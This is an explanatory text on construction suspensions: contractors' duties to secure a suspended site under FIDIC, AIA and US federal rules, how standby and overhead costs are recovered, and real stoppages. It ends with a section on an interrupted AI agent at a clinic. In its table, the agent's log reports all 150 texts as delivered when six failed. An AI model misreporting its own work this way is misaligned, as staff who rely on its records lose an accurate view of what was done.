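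When the Engineer suspends work under clause 8.9 of FIDIC's 2017 Red Book, the contractor must "protect, store and secure" the suspended part "against any deterioration, loss or damage". The works include temporary works, so in the basement pit the contractor must protect the supports as well as any permanent work. The duty applies even if the contractor caused the suspension. In that case it may last longer, because the contractor cannot use clause 8.12 to drop the suspended work after a long wait. It must keep protecting that work until the Engineer allows a restart or the contract ends.

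Clause 17.1 makes the contractor responsible for the care of the works from the commencement date until completion, including during any suspension. The contractor must repair any damage in that time at its own expense, unless clause 17.2 lists the cause. The listed causes include war, natural catastrophes, design errors by the owner that an experienced contractor would not have spotted, and any act or default of the owner's personnel. If the damage has a listed cause, the contractor notifies the Engineer and repairs as much as the Engineer instructs, as a variation.

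Under clause 17.1 alone, a contractor could let the pit flood during the suspension and repair the damage before the restart, but clause 8.9 requires it to prevent the flood. If it does nothing, the Engineer can send a Notice to Correct, requiring it to fix the failure within a reasonable time. If the contractor ignores the notice and the failure is a material breach, the owner can terminate the contract after giving it another 14 days. This is workable for a missing fence but far too slow for a slipping prop. In an emergency, the Engineer can use clause 7.6 to order work urgently needed for the safety of the works, and the owner can bring in others if the contractor doesn't do it.

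Other clauses protect people and neighbouring property. Clause 4.8 requires the contractor to fence, light, guard and watch the works until the owner takes them over. If the pit collapses and injures a pedestrian, the contractor must generally cover claims against the owner under clause 17.4, unless the owner's side was at fault. If the collapse cracks the building next door, the contractor covers those claims only to the extent that its own side was at fault.

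An event beyond the contractor's control, such as a war or a national strike, excuses the contractor only from the obligations the event prevents it from performing. If a strike cuts off concrete deliveries, the building work stops, but the contractor still has to guard the site.

### The American forms

Section 10.2 of the AIA's A201 requires the contractor to take reasonable precautions for the safety of workers and others, and to reasonably protect the work, stored materials and adjacent property. This duty applies throughout the job, so it doesn't depend on the owner suspending work. Its standard of reasonable protection also differs from FIDIC's clause 8.9, which refers to "any" deterioration.

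In US federal construction contracts, the duty to protect a suspended site comes from FAR 52.236-7, not from the suspension clause, which does not mention it. FAR 52.236-7 makes the contractor responsible for all materials delivered and all work performed until the government accepts the entire job, except for any units it has already accepted. A contractor on a half-built hangar therefore carries the risk of a leaking roof during the suspension, just as it did before.

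The forms differ more when the owner ends the contract through no fault of the contractor. FAR 52.249-2 requires the contractor to do whatever is necessary, or whatever the contracting officer directs, to protect property in its possession in which the government has an interest. A201 has a similar rule for the work itself. FIDIC's clause 16.3 requires the contractor to stop everything except the protective work that the Engineer has instructed. If the Engineer forgets to order the pumps kept running, an American contractor should still run them, but a FIDIC contractor has no contractual duty to do so.

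### Duties that no contract can remove

A pedestrian walking past the pit is not a party to the contract. Safety legislation protects her whatever the owner and contractor have agreed.

In Great Britain, the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 require all practicable steps to prevent the collapse of a structure that construction work has left temporarily weak or unstable, if a collapse would endanger anyone. Temporary supports must be able to withstand any foreseeable load and be maintained in that condition. On a project with more than one contractor, the owner must appoint a principal contractor to manage safety. An owner that fails to do so takes on that role's duties.

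The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a competent person to inspect an excavation before each day's work and after every rainstorm, but only when workers can reasonably be expected to be exposed to the danger. If work is suspended and nobody enters the pit, the federal rule may not require any inspections until the crew returns. OSHA's rules protect workers, so protection of the public depends mainly on state and local building codes.

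New York City added an incentive with Local Law 70 of 2009, which let the owner of a stalled site keep its building permit for longer if it told the Department of Buildings about the stoppage and submitted a plan for keeping the site safe. This made sense after the financial crisis, when many owners had run out of money but still hoped to build. The incentive is weakest for owners that have given up on their projects, because they have little use for a permit, and their sites are the most likely to be neglected.

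In Principle describes the Polish construction supervisor's duty to secure a suspended site. That duty also comes from legislation, and a clause that moved the costs of securing the site between the parties would not relieve the supervisor of it.

### Securing the basement pit

Neither FIDIC nor the American forms set out the steps for securing a site. A careful contractor at the basement pit would do roughly the following:

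1. Reach a safe stopping point. If the order arrives while the crew is halfway through installing a row of props, the crew finishes the row, unless that would put it in danger.
2. Stabilize the structure. The designer compares the likely length of the pause with the period the supports were designed for. The crew then adds props or partly refills the pit if necessary, and gives the pumps a backup power supply.
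3. Close off the site. The crew fences the pit, removes the ladders, puts up lights and warning signs, and cuts off power to everything except the pumps, lights and alarms.
4. Store materials and equipment. Reinforcing steel goes off the ground and under cover, and fuel leaves the site. The operator leaves the tower crane free to turn with the wind, so that a gale does not push against its full side.
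5. Record the state of the work. The contractor and the Engineer photograph the pit, measure the position of its walls and the water level, and list every unfinished item and any cracks in the neighbouring buildings.
6. Agree an inspection schedule. It names the inspector, sets the frequency, adds visits after storms, and states how much movement should lead to a call to the designer or an evacuation.
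7. Hand over to whoever will look after the site. That person needs the keys, the drawings, the inspection schedule and the authority to spend money in an emergency.

The order can change. If people are already walking close to the edge, the fence comes first.

The first step can conflict with the order to suspend. The contractor's right to object to an unsafe instruction helps little, because the Engineer has seven days to reply and fresh concrete sets in hours. The Engineer should therefore ask the site manager what is under way before deciding when the suspension takes effect, or state in the instruction that the crew may finish certain operations.

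Under Clause 8.13, when the Engineer gives notice to proceed, the Engineer and the contractor jointly examine the works, the materials and the plant (the machinery that will form part of the finished building). The Engineer records any deterioration, loss, damage or defect that arose during the suspension and gives the contractor the record. The contractor must promptly repair all of it so that the finished works meet the contract.

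The clause requires a joint record at the end of the suspension but not at the beginning. Without the measurements from step 5, the parties may be unable to tell whether a wall moved during the pause or was already out of position, which can decide who pays for the repair. These measurements also help during the pause. The girder at Golden was visibly leaning two days before it fell, and a measurement from the first morning would have given an inspector something to compare the lean with.

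Clause 8.13 also doesn't require the parties to finish the examination before work resumes. However, British and OSHA safety rules require a competent person to inspect a supported excavation before anyone works in it.

### Stop orders with an exception for securing work

A public authority that orders everyone off a site can accidentally forbid the work that would make it safe. A well-drafted order therefore exempts that work.

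New York State closed non-essential construction in March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. The state's guidance let crews continue emergency work, including projects that would be unsafe to leave unfinished, until they could safely shut the site. A crew halfway through replacing a building's supports, for example, could keep working until the building was stable, and then had to leave.

The US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which regulates wind farms in federal waters, has stopped several projects during construction. Its *Director's Order* (2025), dated 22 August, required Revolution Wind to halt all ongoing activities so that the agency could address concerns from a federal review. *Ørsted's Revolution Wind Project Hit with Federal Stop-Work Order at 80% Completion* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the developer had installed all the foundations and 45 of the 65 turbines.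 The developer replied that it was stopping its offshore activities and taking steps to keep workers and the environment safe.

On 22 December 2025 the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) suspended five offshore wind projects for 90 days, citing national security, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026). In its letter to Empire Wind, off New York, BOEM allowed any activities necessary to respond to emergencies or to prevent harm to health, safety and the environment, including during any extension of the suspension. BOEM didn't require the developer to seek approval for each activity, which helps in an emergency, but the two could disagree about what is necessary.

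There was a lot to secure. Energy Global's *Empire receives stop work order from U.S. Department of the Interior's BOEM* describes a project more than 60% complete, with crews digging trenches and laying cable, and dozens of vessels and about 1,000 people at work. But permission to secure a site does not provide the money to do it. In the court filing *Empire Leaseholder LLC v. Burgum*, the developer complained that the order prevented it from drawing on the construction loan that paid its employees and contractors. It also said a 90-day delay would probably end the project, because specialized vessels had to arrive in a fixed sequence. The developer wanted a judge to lift the order, so it had reason to stress the harm. All five projects had obtained preliminary injunctions, temporary court orders in their favour, by 2 February 2026, so they needed the exception for six weeks at most.

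### The Massey Tunnel request

In November 2026 Lorne Doerkson, the incoming premier of British Columbia, tried to limit a project without stopping work on the site. His party had campaigned on replacing a planned C$8.5 billion tunnel under the Fraser River with a ten-lane bridge. Western Standard's *Doerkson asks NDP to pause tunnel-specific work on Massey crossing* reports that he asked the outgoing government to make no new commitments that would tie the province to the tunnel, including contracts, change orders and procurement decisions. Necessary work was to continue until his cabinet could settle the project's direction. According to Global News' *Lorne Doerkson sends letter to outgoing NDP government about Massey Tunnel project*, he asked that all work be able to support a bridge.

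"We are not asking for all work to stop," Doerkson said in a statement quoted in EconoTimes' *Doerkson Asks B.C. to Hold Tunnel-Only Commitments at Massey Crossing* (2026). He had no power to order a suspension then. The transportation ministry said it was already acting in line with the request, because a caretaker government honours existing contracts but avoids decisions that would limit its successor. The outgoing minister, Mike Farnworth, accused Doerkson of preparing either to break his promise or to blame someone else for its cost.

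The request came at a relatively safe time. In January, crews had started clearing trees, moving utilities and preparing a casting basin, the dry enclosure where they would build the tunnel's concrete sections. They had not begun the tunnel itself, and the province had not awarded the main contracts. Sorting work by whether it would suit either design still has a weakness. A bridge may have no use for the basin, but someone would have to keep it safe if work on it stopped. Doerkson's allowance for "necessary work" would presumably cover that.

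After his first cabinet meeting on 25 November, Doerkson announced that the government would post a notice of intent for the design of a bridge. Fraser Valley News Network's *New BC Premier and Cabinet Move Forward to Eliminate SOGI-123* (2026) reports that he said this was not the "final decision".

### When the contractor has not been paid

The duty to protect in FIDIC's clause 8.9 covers suspensions that the Engineer orders, so on its wording it doesn't apply when an unpaid contractor stops work under clause 16.1. But the contract is still in force, so clause 17.1 leaves the contractor responsible for the care of the works. If the contractor sends the guards home and thieves strip the site, it must repair the damage at its own expense. Clause 8.13's joint examination doesn't clearly apply either, because it follows a notice from the Engineer to proceed. When the owner pays, the contractor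 must resume normal work as soon as reasonably practicable.

English law may give an unpaid contractor more freedom. Section 112 of the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, as amended, lets the contractor suspend "any or all" of its obligations to the owner. Read literally, this includes guarding the site and running the pumps. A reasonable argument for allowing this is that guards and pumps cost money, which the owner has failed to pay. But the right covers only the contractor's contractual obligations to the owner, not safety regulations, so a contractor that turned off the pumps and let the pit collapse into the street could still be prosecuted.

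Sometimes work stops because the owner's funding has failed. The Gateway Development Commission, which is building a rail tunnel under the Hudson River, sued the US government over withheld funds and paused construction on 6 February 2026. Mass Transit's *Hudson Tunnel Project to resume construction after funding was fully disbursed* (2026) reports that the first $30 million of the $205 million owed arrived on 13 February. The commission kept construction paused while it worked out with its contractors how to use the money. The rest arrived by 18 February, and the commission expected to restart the following week. An owner in this position has to pay for securing the site when it cannot pay for building, so it makes sense to set aside a reserve before the funds run out.

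### When the owner dismisses the contractor

Under clause 17.1, the contractor's responsibility for the care of the works ends on the day the contract ends. If the owner dismisses the contractor for default, the contractor must immediately follow the owner's reasonable instructions for protecting life, property or the works. It must also hand over its documents and leave the site. The owner may then complete the works itself or bring in others, who can use the contractor's equipment and temporary works until they finish, so the pit's supports can stay in place.

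The site is at risk between the old crew's departure and the new crew's arrival. If an owner dismisses the contractor on a Friday afternoon, sends no protective instructions and has no replacement until Monday, it is responsible for an unattended open pit all weekend. The owner should have the instructions and the replacement crew ready before it sends the final notice. A contractor dismissed for insolvency may have no staff left to carry out the instructions.

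An owner that ends a FIDIC contract for its own convenience may not carry out any part of the works, or let anyone else do so, until it has paid the contractor what it owes for the termination. That payment can fall due as late as 112 days after the contractor submits its figures. Pumping and inspecting probably don't count as carrying out the works, but installing more props might, because the works include temporary works. The simplest solution is for the Engineer to instruct the departing contractor to do the protective work. Clause 16.3 allows this, and the contractor can claim its cost plus profit.

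When the owner terminates the contract for convenience, or the contractor terminates it, the contractor has to hand over only the documents it has been paid for. If these don't include the calculations for the supports, the owner may not know how long the pit can stay open.

### When damage happens on a well-secured site

Suppose the contractor secures the pit properly, but thieves cut through the fence and steal two pumps meant for the finished building's drainage. Clause 8.13 requires the contractor to replace them, whoever was to blame. The clauses on who pays conflict with each other. Clause 17.1 makes the contractor pay for damage from any cause not listed in clause 17.2, and ordinary theft isn't listed.

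Clause 8.10, however, entitles the contractor to the costs of resuming work after the Engineer's suspension, except the cost of repairing damage caused by the contractor's failure to protect the works. The contractor could argue that this exception would be pointless if it had to pay for all damage anyway. The owner could reply that clause 17.1, not clause 8.10, allocates the risk of damage, and that its list of exceptions is closed. The contractor's argument gives the exception in clause 8.10 a purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of clause 17.1. Parties can avoid the dispute by settling the point in the particular conditions.

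Damage caused by the suspension itself is an easier case. Suppose the original programme would have covered steel bars with concrete in two weeks, but the suspension leaves them in the open for ten months and they rust through despite a coating of cement slurry. FIDIC counts the Engineer among the owner's personnel, and clause 17.2 exempts the contractor from liability for damage caused by any act of those personnel. The contractor can therefore argue that the Engineer's order to suspend caused the loss and that the owner should pay for the new bars.

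### When securing becomes building

The best way to protect the pit during a long pause would be to build the basement walls and slabs, but that is the work the owner ordered the contractor to stop. If the contractor builds them anyway, it disobeys the order, and an owner that was about to cancel the project may have to argue over the price of a basement it doesn't want.

The contractor also has a financial interest in taking a broad view of what is necessary. The Red Book pays for work by measured quantity, so the contractor would earn much more from each slab than from a fence and an inspection. BOEM's exception for Empire Wind raises the same difficulty. A developer could claim that burying a cable already lying on the seabed prevents an accident with a fishing boat's anchor. The claim might well be true, but burying the cable also advances the project.

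A sensible limit is the least work that will keep the site safe for the expected length of the pause. A five-week pause might call for inspections and pumping, while a year-long one might require either refilling the pit and digging it out again later, or building the slabs. The contractor can explain the options and their risks, but the choice also depends on the owner's plans for the project, so the Engineer should decide in writing.

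When there is immediate danger, such as a prop starting to slip at two in the morning, the contractor should clear the area and, if the crew can do so safely, install another prop without waiting for the Engineer. The next morning it should tell the Engineer what it did, with photographs, and ask for instructions before going any further.

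## Paying for standby, preservation and remobilization

Props, pumps, guards and idle excavators all cost money while the owner decides what to do about a suspended project. Construction contracts divide these costs between owner and contractor according to why the work stopped, how long it stopped and what the contractor did in the meantime.

### Six kinds of cost

A long suspension of the basement pit could produce all of the following costs.

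| Cost | Example at the pit | When the contractor may have to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle people and equipment (standby cost) | Wages for a crew with nothing to do, hire of an unused excavator | It could have moved the crew or returned the machine |
| Preservation | Pumps, guards, inspections, extra props | It would have spent the money without the pause |
| Leaving the site | Lorries to take the crane away | The crane was about to leave anyway |
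| Remobilization | Bringing the crane back, training new workers | A pause that the owner need not pay for would have required it too |
| Repair of deterioration | New steel bars in place of rusted ones | It failed to protect the old ones |
| Unabsorbed head-office overhead | Rent, accountants, insurance, senior managers | The project still finished on time, or other work covered the cost |

The contractor has to show that the pause caused each cost. A bill for one day's pumping is weak evidence of this, because the crew would have pumped the pit during normal work too. But if the pause delays completion by five months, the pumps run for five extra months, and the contractor can claim the cost of those months.

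A contractor whose own defective work caused the suspension generally bears all the costs in the table. A contractor whose only fault was neglecting the site can still claim the cost of its idle crew.

The contractor also has to rule out other causes of the delay. Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Contractor's Failure to Provide Critical Path Analysis Can Be Fatal* quotes a 2025 ruling by the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over civilian agencies' contracts. The claimant, Quality Trust, had to show that the government was the sole direct cause of its extra loss and that nothing else would have delayed it in the same period. Contractors usually try to prove this with a critical path analysis, which identifies the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date and shows which event pushed that date back.

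Bad weather makes the causes of a delay harder to separate. Hurricane Harvey and the government's resulting suspension order delayed Granite Construction for 49 days. The government agreed to pay for 30 of those days but argued that a separate clause on bad weather governed the other 19. Such clauses usually give a contractor more time but no money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Contract Clause for Weather Delays Does Not Override Suspension of Work Clause* (2021) reports that the Armed Services Board rejected the argument.

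A contractor also has to limit its own loss. Suppose it keeps a hired excavator at the pit for five months at $1,000 a day, when it could have returned the machine and hired another later, paying $6,000 for transport. It will struggle to recover much more than the $6,000 and the hire charges for the days it reasonably needed to see that the pause would be long.

### Head-office overhead and the Eichleay formula

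A contractor's head office serves all its projects, so the contractor expects each project's payments to cover a share of costs such as rent and accountants. When an owner suspends one project, its payments stop but the head-office costs continue. The part of those costs that no project then covers is called "unabsorbed" overhead.

The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals adopted a formula for estimating it in 1960, in a claim by a company called Eichleay. Suppose that during a contract lasting 600 days the contractor bills $12 million on that contract and $40 million on all its work, and spends $4 million on its head office. The calculation has three steps:

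1. Find the contract's share of the overhead: $12 million ÷ $40 million × $4 million = $1.2 million.
2. Divide by the days of performance: $1.2 million ÷ 600 = $2,000 a day.
3. Multiply the daily rate by the number of days of delay.

The result depends partly on business unrelated to the suspension. If the contractor had billed $60 million in total and spent the same amount on its head office as before, the contract's share would fall to a fifth and the daily rate to about $1,333. The formula also assigns the contract a share of overhead whether or not the delay increased head office spending.

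Not all courts have accepted the Eichleay formula. Arnold & Porter's *New Life for the Eichleay Formula* (1994) reports that New York and Texas courts refused to use it in construction delay cases, and that federal boards began to reject it in the early 1980s. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which reviews the boards' decisions, endorsed the formula in 1984 and has since required it for federal contracts on which work has begun. A contractor on a state or private project has to check whether its own courts accept it.

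The number of days in the third step is often smaller than the length of the suspension. In the Federal Circuit's *West v. All State Boiler, Inc.* (1998), a contractor replacing boilers at a veterans' hospital in Massachusetts found suspected asbestos on the second day of demolition. The government suspended all work for 58 days, and the contractor finished 22 days late. It claimed overhead for all 58 days at $718 a day and received it for 22 days, a total of $15,796.

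The judges reasoned that a contractor allocates overhead to a job based on how long it expects the job to take. If the job finishes on time despite a pause, the next job starts as planned and covers that share of the overhead. The contractor loses money only when the old job runs past its end date and keeps the contractor from starting the next one. A contractor that finishes on time can still recover if it proves that it intended to finish early, was able to, and would have done so if not for the government's actions. All State Boiler said it had planned to finish 90 days early, but its plan relied on temporary boilers that the government had refused to allow.

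Being late because of the government isn't enough, since the contractor must also have been on "standby". This has a narrower meaning here than standby cost, and does not depend on workers sitting idle at the site. In the Federal Circuit's *P.J. Dick Incorporated v. Principi* (2003), the judges explained that a written order is sufficient proof if it suspends all the work for an uncertain time and requires the contractor to stay ready to resume at short notice. Without such an order the contractor has to prove three things:

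- The delay was substantial and nobody knew when it would end.
- The contractor had to be able to return at full speed immediately.
- Most or all of the work on the contract had stopped.

P.J. Dick failed on the last of these. It finished a hospital extension in Michigan 260 days late, after the government issued more than 400 change orders. But even in the worst period it complained about, it billed 47% of what it had billed the month before. It recovered its overhead only because the parties had agreed on daily rates for any delay that counted under the suspension clause.

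Once a contractor has shown that it was on standby, the government can answer with evidence that the contractor could practicably have found replacement work. Ordinary new jobs don't count, because a healthy company would have taken those on anyway. The judges in the boiler case gave the example of a firm that normally wins multi-million-dollar contracts and takes a $100,000 one to fill the gap. They expected this defence to succeed very rarely, and pointed out that the government can avoid paying more simply by fixing a return date when it suspends the work, or by allowing the contractor time to remobilize at the end. The contractor can then send its people elsewhere, so it isn't on standby.

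The second method saved the government money in the Federal Circuit's *Mech-Con Corporation v. West* (1995). Mech-Con was upgrading fire alarms at an army base when the government found that it could not install the transmission lines it had promised. The company left the site, waited 289 days for a decision, and then had more than three months to return. It claimed overhead for 399 days but recovered it for only 289, at $152.50 a day, or $44,072.50. Mech-Con could still recover after leaving the site because the government had accepted that it had to stand ready to return. The Federal Circuit has explained that it doesn't require contractors to keep idle workers on site because they would then lose their claims by sensibly sending those workers to other jobs.

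The formula cannot be used for a job that never began. In the Federal Circuit's *Nicon, Inc. v. United States* (2003), the government kept Nicon waiting 288 days to start repairing a dormitory, then cancelled the contract. Nicon had no billings or days of performance to put into the formula. The court sent the case back so that Nicon could try to prove it had been on standby and, if it succeeded, recover its overhead in the termination settlement by some other reasonable method.

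### Ten days out of 114

A contractor's claim under the US federal suspension clause depends on how many days of delay a board finds unreasonable. In *Gideon Contracting, LLC* (Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, 2025), Gideon had a contract worth just under $1 million with the Army Corps of Engineers to repair a dam in Oklahoma, including the conduit that carries water out of the lake. The contract let the government consider releasing water through the conduit once the lake reached 451 feet above sea level, and required a release at 462 feet. In 2021 the Corps stopped the work twice to release water, which delayed Gideon by 20 days and then by 94. Gideon claimed about $314,000 for 86 days.

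The government answered that rain had caused the suspensions, that unusual rain is an act of God, and that Gideon should therefore get more time but no money. The Board disagreed because the Corps had chosen to release the water to manage its own lake, and the contract included a statement that it might do so.

Gideon still lost most of its claim. At the first suspension the lake stood at 448 feet, too low for the contract to authorize a release. But Gideon had agreed that the Corps should lower the lake to 438 feet, and when an email suggested that the Corps might stop at 441, Gideon asked it to keep going. The Board concluded that most of this pause had not harmed the company. The lake fell below 438 feet on 21 March, but the releases continued until 24 March and nobody could explain why. The Board awarded compensation for those three days.

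The lake was above 451 feet when the Corps ordered the second suspension. For this suspension, the Board relied on an older court ruling that an owner cannot be acting unreasonably when it uses a contractual right to suspend work in particular circumstances. The release took almost ten weeks instead of the two and a half the Corps had expected, but the contract allowed suspension for that purpose. The lake reached 438 feet on 12 July. The Corps then kept the site closed for another week because of a rain forecast, and the Board awarded those seven days because the forecast contained no specifics.

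The Board decided only which days count and left the parties to work out the amount. The government had also demanded $119,240 from Gideon for finishing late. The Board rejected the demand because the government first raised the issue more than a year after the work was complete.

### A 150-day pause under the federal clause

Suppose the contracting officer suspends all work by the contractor with the $2,000 daily rate. The written order gives no restart date and requires the contractor to be ready to return at short notice. The contractor moves its crew to a nearby project and keeps a few people on site to run the pumps and inspect the works, at a cost of $1,500 a day. The suspension lasts 150 days and the project finishes 150 days late. A board finds that 60 days would have been reasonable and the other 90 were not.

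For those 90 days the contractor recovers $135,000 for preservation (90 × $1,500) and $180,000 for overhead (90 × $2,000), a total of $315,000. It bears $210,000 of the same costs for the first 60 days and receives no profit. The overhead recovery depends on how late the contractor finishes. If it had made up time and finished only 50 days late, it could have claimed at most 50 days of overhead, or $100,000.

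Bringing the crew and machines back costs another $70,000, and the contractor has a weaker case for recovering it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation clause pays for cost increases "necessarily caused" by the unreasonable suspension. If the crew would have left and returned even in a 60-day pause, the unreasonable 90 days did not cause the $70,000, and the government owes none of it. The Gideon decision supports this reading. Getting back to work after the second suspension took until 3 August, partly because of leaks, and the Board awarded nothing for the remobilization even though the last week of the suspension had been unreasonable.

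The amount the contractor can claim depends on the facts. If it kept its crew on site, expecting a short pause, and sent it away on day 70, a 60-day pause would have involved no remobilization, and the contractor could claim the whole $70,000. If returning after 60 days would have cost $55,000, and the extra wait raised the price because the crane had gone to another job, the contractor could claim the $15,000 difference. It therefore helps to record, on the day the crew leaves, why it is leaving and how long a pause it would have waited through on site.

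A contractor that claims both remobilization and overhead can expect to be asked whether the claims are consistent, because a crew that needs weeks to come back was arguably not ready to resume at full speed. In this example the written order settles the point, but if the contracting officer had ended the suspension with a month's notice, the contractor would have lost the overhead for that month, as Mech-Con did.

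### The same pause under FIDIC

Clause 8.10 of FIDIC's 2017 Red Book covers the cost of complying with the Engineer's suspension and of resuming work afterwards. The clause has no test of reasonableness, so a contractor that did not cause the suspension can claim from the first day. It can also claim the $70,000 for returning to the site, because that is part of resuming work.

The equivalent clause in the 1999 edition, 8.9, gives the contractor its "Cost". Osborne Clarke's *Operation of the standard forms* quotes the 1999 definition, which covers expenditure reasonably incurred on or off the site, including overheads but not profit. The 2017 edition also allows profit, giving the contractor "Cost Plus Profit" under clause 8.10. According to the consultancy HKA's comparison of the two editions, the profit is 5% unless the contract data, the schedule of details specific to the project, states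 another rate.

| | US federal clause | FIDIC 1999 | FIDIC 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation at $1,500 a day | $135,000 (90 days) | $225,000 (150 days) | $225,000 (150 days) |
| Overhead at $2,000 a day | $180,000 (90 days) | $300,000 (150 days) | $300,000 (150 days) |
| Remobilization | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Profit | $0 | $0 | $29,750 |
| Total | $315,000 | $595,000 | $624,750 |

The overhead line is the least certain of the FIDIC figures. FIDIC prescribes no formula, so the contractor could offer the Eichleay rate as an estimate, and the owner could insist on proof of what the contractor's head office actually spent. According to Osborne Clarke, the contractor must also give notice of its claim within 28 days of when it became aware, or should have become aware, of the event. This applies even when the Engineer ordered the suspension. The federal clause sets no such notice deadline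 for an ordered suspension.

Both FIDIC columns are zero if the particular conditions remove the contractor's right to costs, as they often do on public projects in Poland.

### Three projects that stopped

For real pauses, the public figures tend to describe the whole project, and few isolate the cost of stopping.

Work on the Hudson River tunnel paused for about three weeks in February 2026, putting some 1,000 jobs at risk. Mikie Sherrill, the governor of New Jersey, said the stoppage had "probably" cost the project millions of dollars, according to Mass Transit. She gave no breakdown, and she was fighting the federal government at the time over $205 million it had withheld from the project. That sum is not the cost of the pause. What the contractors are paid for the pause would normally depend on their contracts with the Gateway Development Commission, which New York and New Jersey created,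 and not on the US federal suspension clause.

The table's six kinds of cost do not include renegotiating contractors' bids after a long pause. Tom Wright, who heads a regional planning association, asked how long a pause could last before that became necessary. A year-old bid may no longer cover the work if steel prices and wages have risen. Mass Transit (2026) reported when work restarted that awards of two further contracts were still on hold, and that the commission expected to stop again in two to three months if federal payments did not continue. Contractors then have to decide whether to keep a full crew for a site that may close again in the spring.

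A much longer pause began in March 2023, when the British government halted work for at least two years on Euston station in London, the planned terminus of the HS2 high-speed railway. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported that spring that the station's expected cost had reached £4.8 billion, against an original budget of £2.6 billion. That overrun explains why ministers wanted to rethink the station, but it built up before the pause, so it isn't a measure of what stopping cost.

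The trade magazine Building reported in July 2023 that more than 1,000 people had left the Euston station project since the pause was announced and that the design team had shrunk from 500 to six. Mace, one of the two main contractors, had 40 staff there, down from 180. Its chief executive, Mark Reynolds, said that Mace had found other work for its people but that other firms in the supply chain had not. In its October 2024 budget the government committed money to begin tunnelling to Euston. Restarting the station after such a cut requires rebuilding a design team as well as bringing back cranes, and the new engineers have to learn why the old ones made their choices.

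The stalled Wayanad tunnel in Kerala shows how much standby can cost. Work stopped after the landslide of July 2026, and the state government has refused a restart until an expert committee reports. The committee was given a month but had not reported after four. Onmanorama's *Stalled Wayanad tunnel work could mean additional cost of ₹865 crore* gives the Public Works Department's estimates. The tunnel contractor had already run up about ₹100 crore (a crore is ten million rupees) in charges for idle machinery and workers, roughly ₹25 crore a month, and the contractor for the road and bridges could face ₹150 crore. The department warned that the delay could raise the project's total cost from ₹2,134.5 crore to ₹3,000 crore and its duration from four years to six.

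The idle time so far is a small part of that increase. Missing a dry season matters more, because the department expects the stretches where work has begun to be more vulnerable in the next monsoon. The department wanted work to resume, so its estimates may be too high.

It is still undecided who should pay at Wayanad, though the machines cost the same each day whoever is responsible. If the state stopped the work for its own reasons, ₹100 crore looks like an ordinary standby claim. But the landslide involved earth that the project had dumped. If the investigators blame the contractor for how it dumped that earth, the contractor would have to pay under a contract with the usual exclusion for fault.

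### Whether payment makes it easier to stop

If a contract lets the owner suspend work at a known price, the owner can stop work without proving that the contractor did anything wrong. A contractor that gets its costs back loses little by obeying, so it has less reason to delay, to argue that a danger is exaggerated, or to keep quiet about a crack that might lead the Engineer to close the site. The owner also has a reason to decide quickly, since each extra week of indecision adds to its bill.

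Partial payment weakens both effects. In the worked example, the pause costs the contractor $595,000, and the US government pays $315,000 of that. The contractor loses $280,000 by complying, which gives it a good reason to fight the order. The government pays only slightly more than half the cost of its own decision, and none of it if it makes up its mind within 60 days.

Under the federal clause, a contractor loses money for every day of a reasonable suspension. Defenders of the clause can reply that contractors know the rule when they bid and raise their prices to cover unpaid pauses, so the government pays for them over many contracts. That may make the rule fair on average, but the allowance is already in the price when the order comes, so it doesn't reduce the loss from each further day the site stays closed.

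The Gideon decision makes this worse. Gideon cooperated with the first suspension, agreed that the lake should come down and asked the Corps to finish the job properly. The Board then counted that agreement against Gideon. A lawyer who has read the decision would probably advise the next contractor to object in writing, or at least state that its consent doesn't waive its costs. The rule encourages the kind of resistance that a payment rule should remove.

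Slow payment has a similar effect. Gideon's second suspension ended in the summer of 2021, and in May 2025 the parties still had to settle the amount. In *Al Ghanim Combined Group WLL* (2026), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals awarded a contractor $34,320.11 plus interest for time spent in 2018 waiting for security escorts at a base in Kuwait. A large company can wait eight years for such a sum, but a small subcontractor may not be able to.

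An owner that must pay the full cost of a suspension may restart too early or not stop at all, even when there is a danger. At Wayanad, the department cited idling charges when it pressed for work to resume before the investigators had reported. Even under FIDIC's 2017 terms, a suspension can leave a contractor worse off than if work had continued. Mace and its partner had budgeted for about £350 million of work at Euston in 2023. A contractor earning a 5% margin on that work would make £17.5 million, but it would make far less from having its standby costs repaid with 5% on top. Reynolds called the government's handling of the pause "absolutely shameful", although Mace had redeployed its own people.

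The rule on fault is the hardest to get right. A contractor that discovers its own weak concrete isn't paid for the stoppage if the Engineer then stops the work, so it has a reason to hide the defect when stopping matters most. But paying for such stoppages would reward bad concrete. FIDIC and the US federal clause both deny payment despite the incentive to hide defects, and rely on inspection to find them.

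Changing the US federal clause so that the government pays for preservation from the first day of a suspension would cost it fairly little, adding $90,000 to its bill in the worked example. Currently, the contractor must keep the site safe at its own expense during the reasonable part of a suspension, so it can save money by turning off the pumps. The change would remove that incentive, and the reasonableness test would still apply to overhead and idle time.

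## What an interrupted AI agent leaves behind

A suspended basement pit needs someone to keep its pumps running, whereas the clinic needs someone to stop its old booking system from switching off at midnight. The stopped agent also left other things unfinished, some of which staff can fix much more easily than others.

### Eight kinds of leftover effect

A leftover effect is erasable if staff can remove it completely, for example by deleting a record that nobody has read. It is offsettable if it remains but a new action can make up for it, such as a refund for a payment. If neither is possible, it is irreversible. The table adds plausible details to the clinic's case to cover the main kinds.

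| Leftover effect | Example at the clinic | How far staff can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call still running | The old system is still exporting ten years of patient records at the agent's request | Erasable, if they cancel the export and delete the file |
| Half-written file or record | A new appointment has a patient and a date but no doctor | Erasable, until someone relies on it |
| Open transaction or lock | The old system refuses new bookings | Erasable, but some patients may already have gone elsewhere |
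| Order, booking or payment | The agent has bought 5,000 text messages in advance | Offsettable, if the supplier gives a refund |
| Work passed to another agent | A second agent is phoning patients who did not answer their texts | Erasable for calls not yet made, at best offsettable for the rest |
| Scheduled job | The old system will switch off at midnight | Erasable until midnight |
| Access permission still live | The agent's passwords for both systems still work | Erasable, apart from anything someone has already done with them |
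| Mistaken record of the work | The agent's log lists all 150 texts as delivered, but six went to old phone numbers | Erasable, if staff notice before they act on it |

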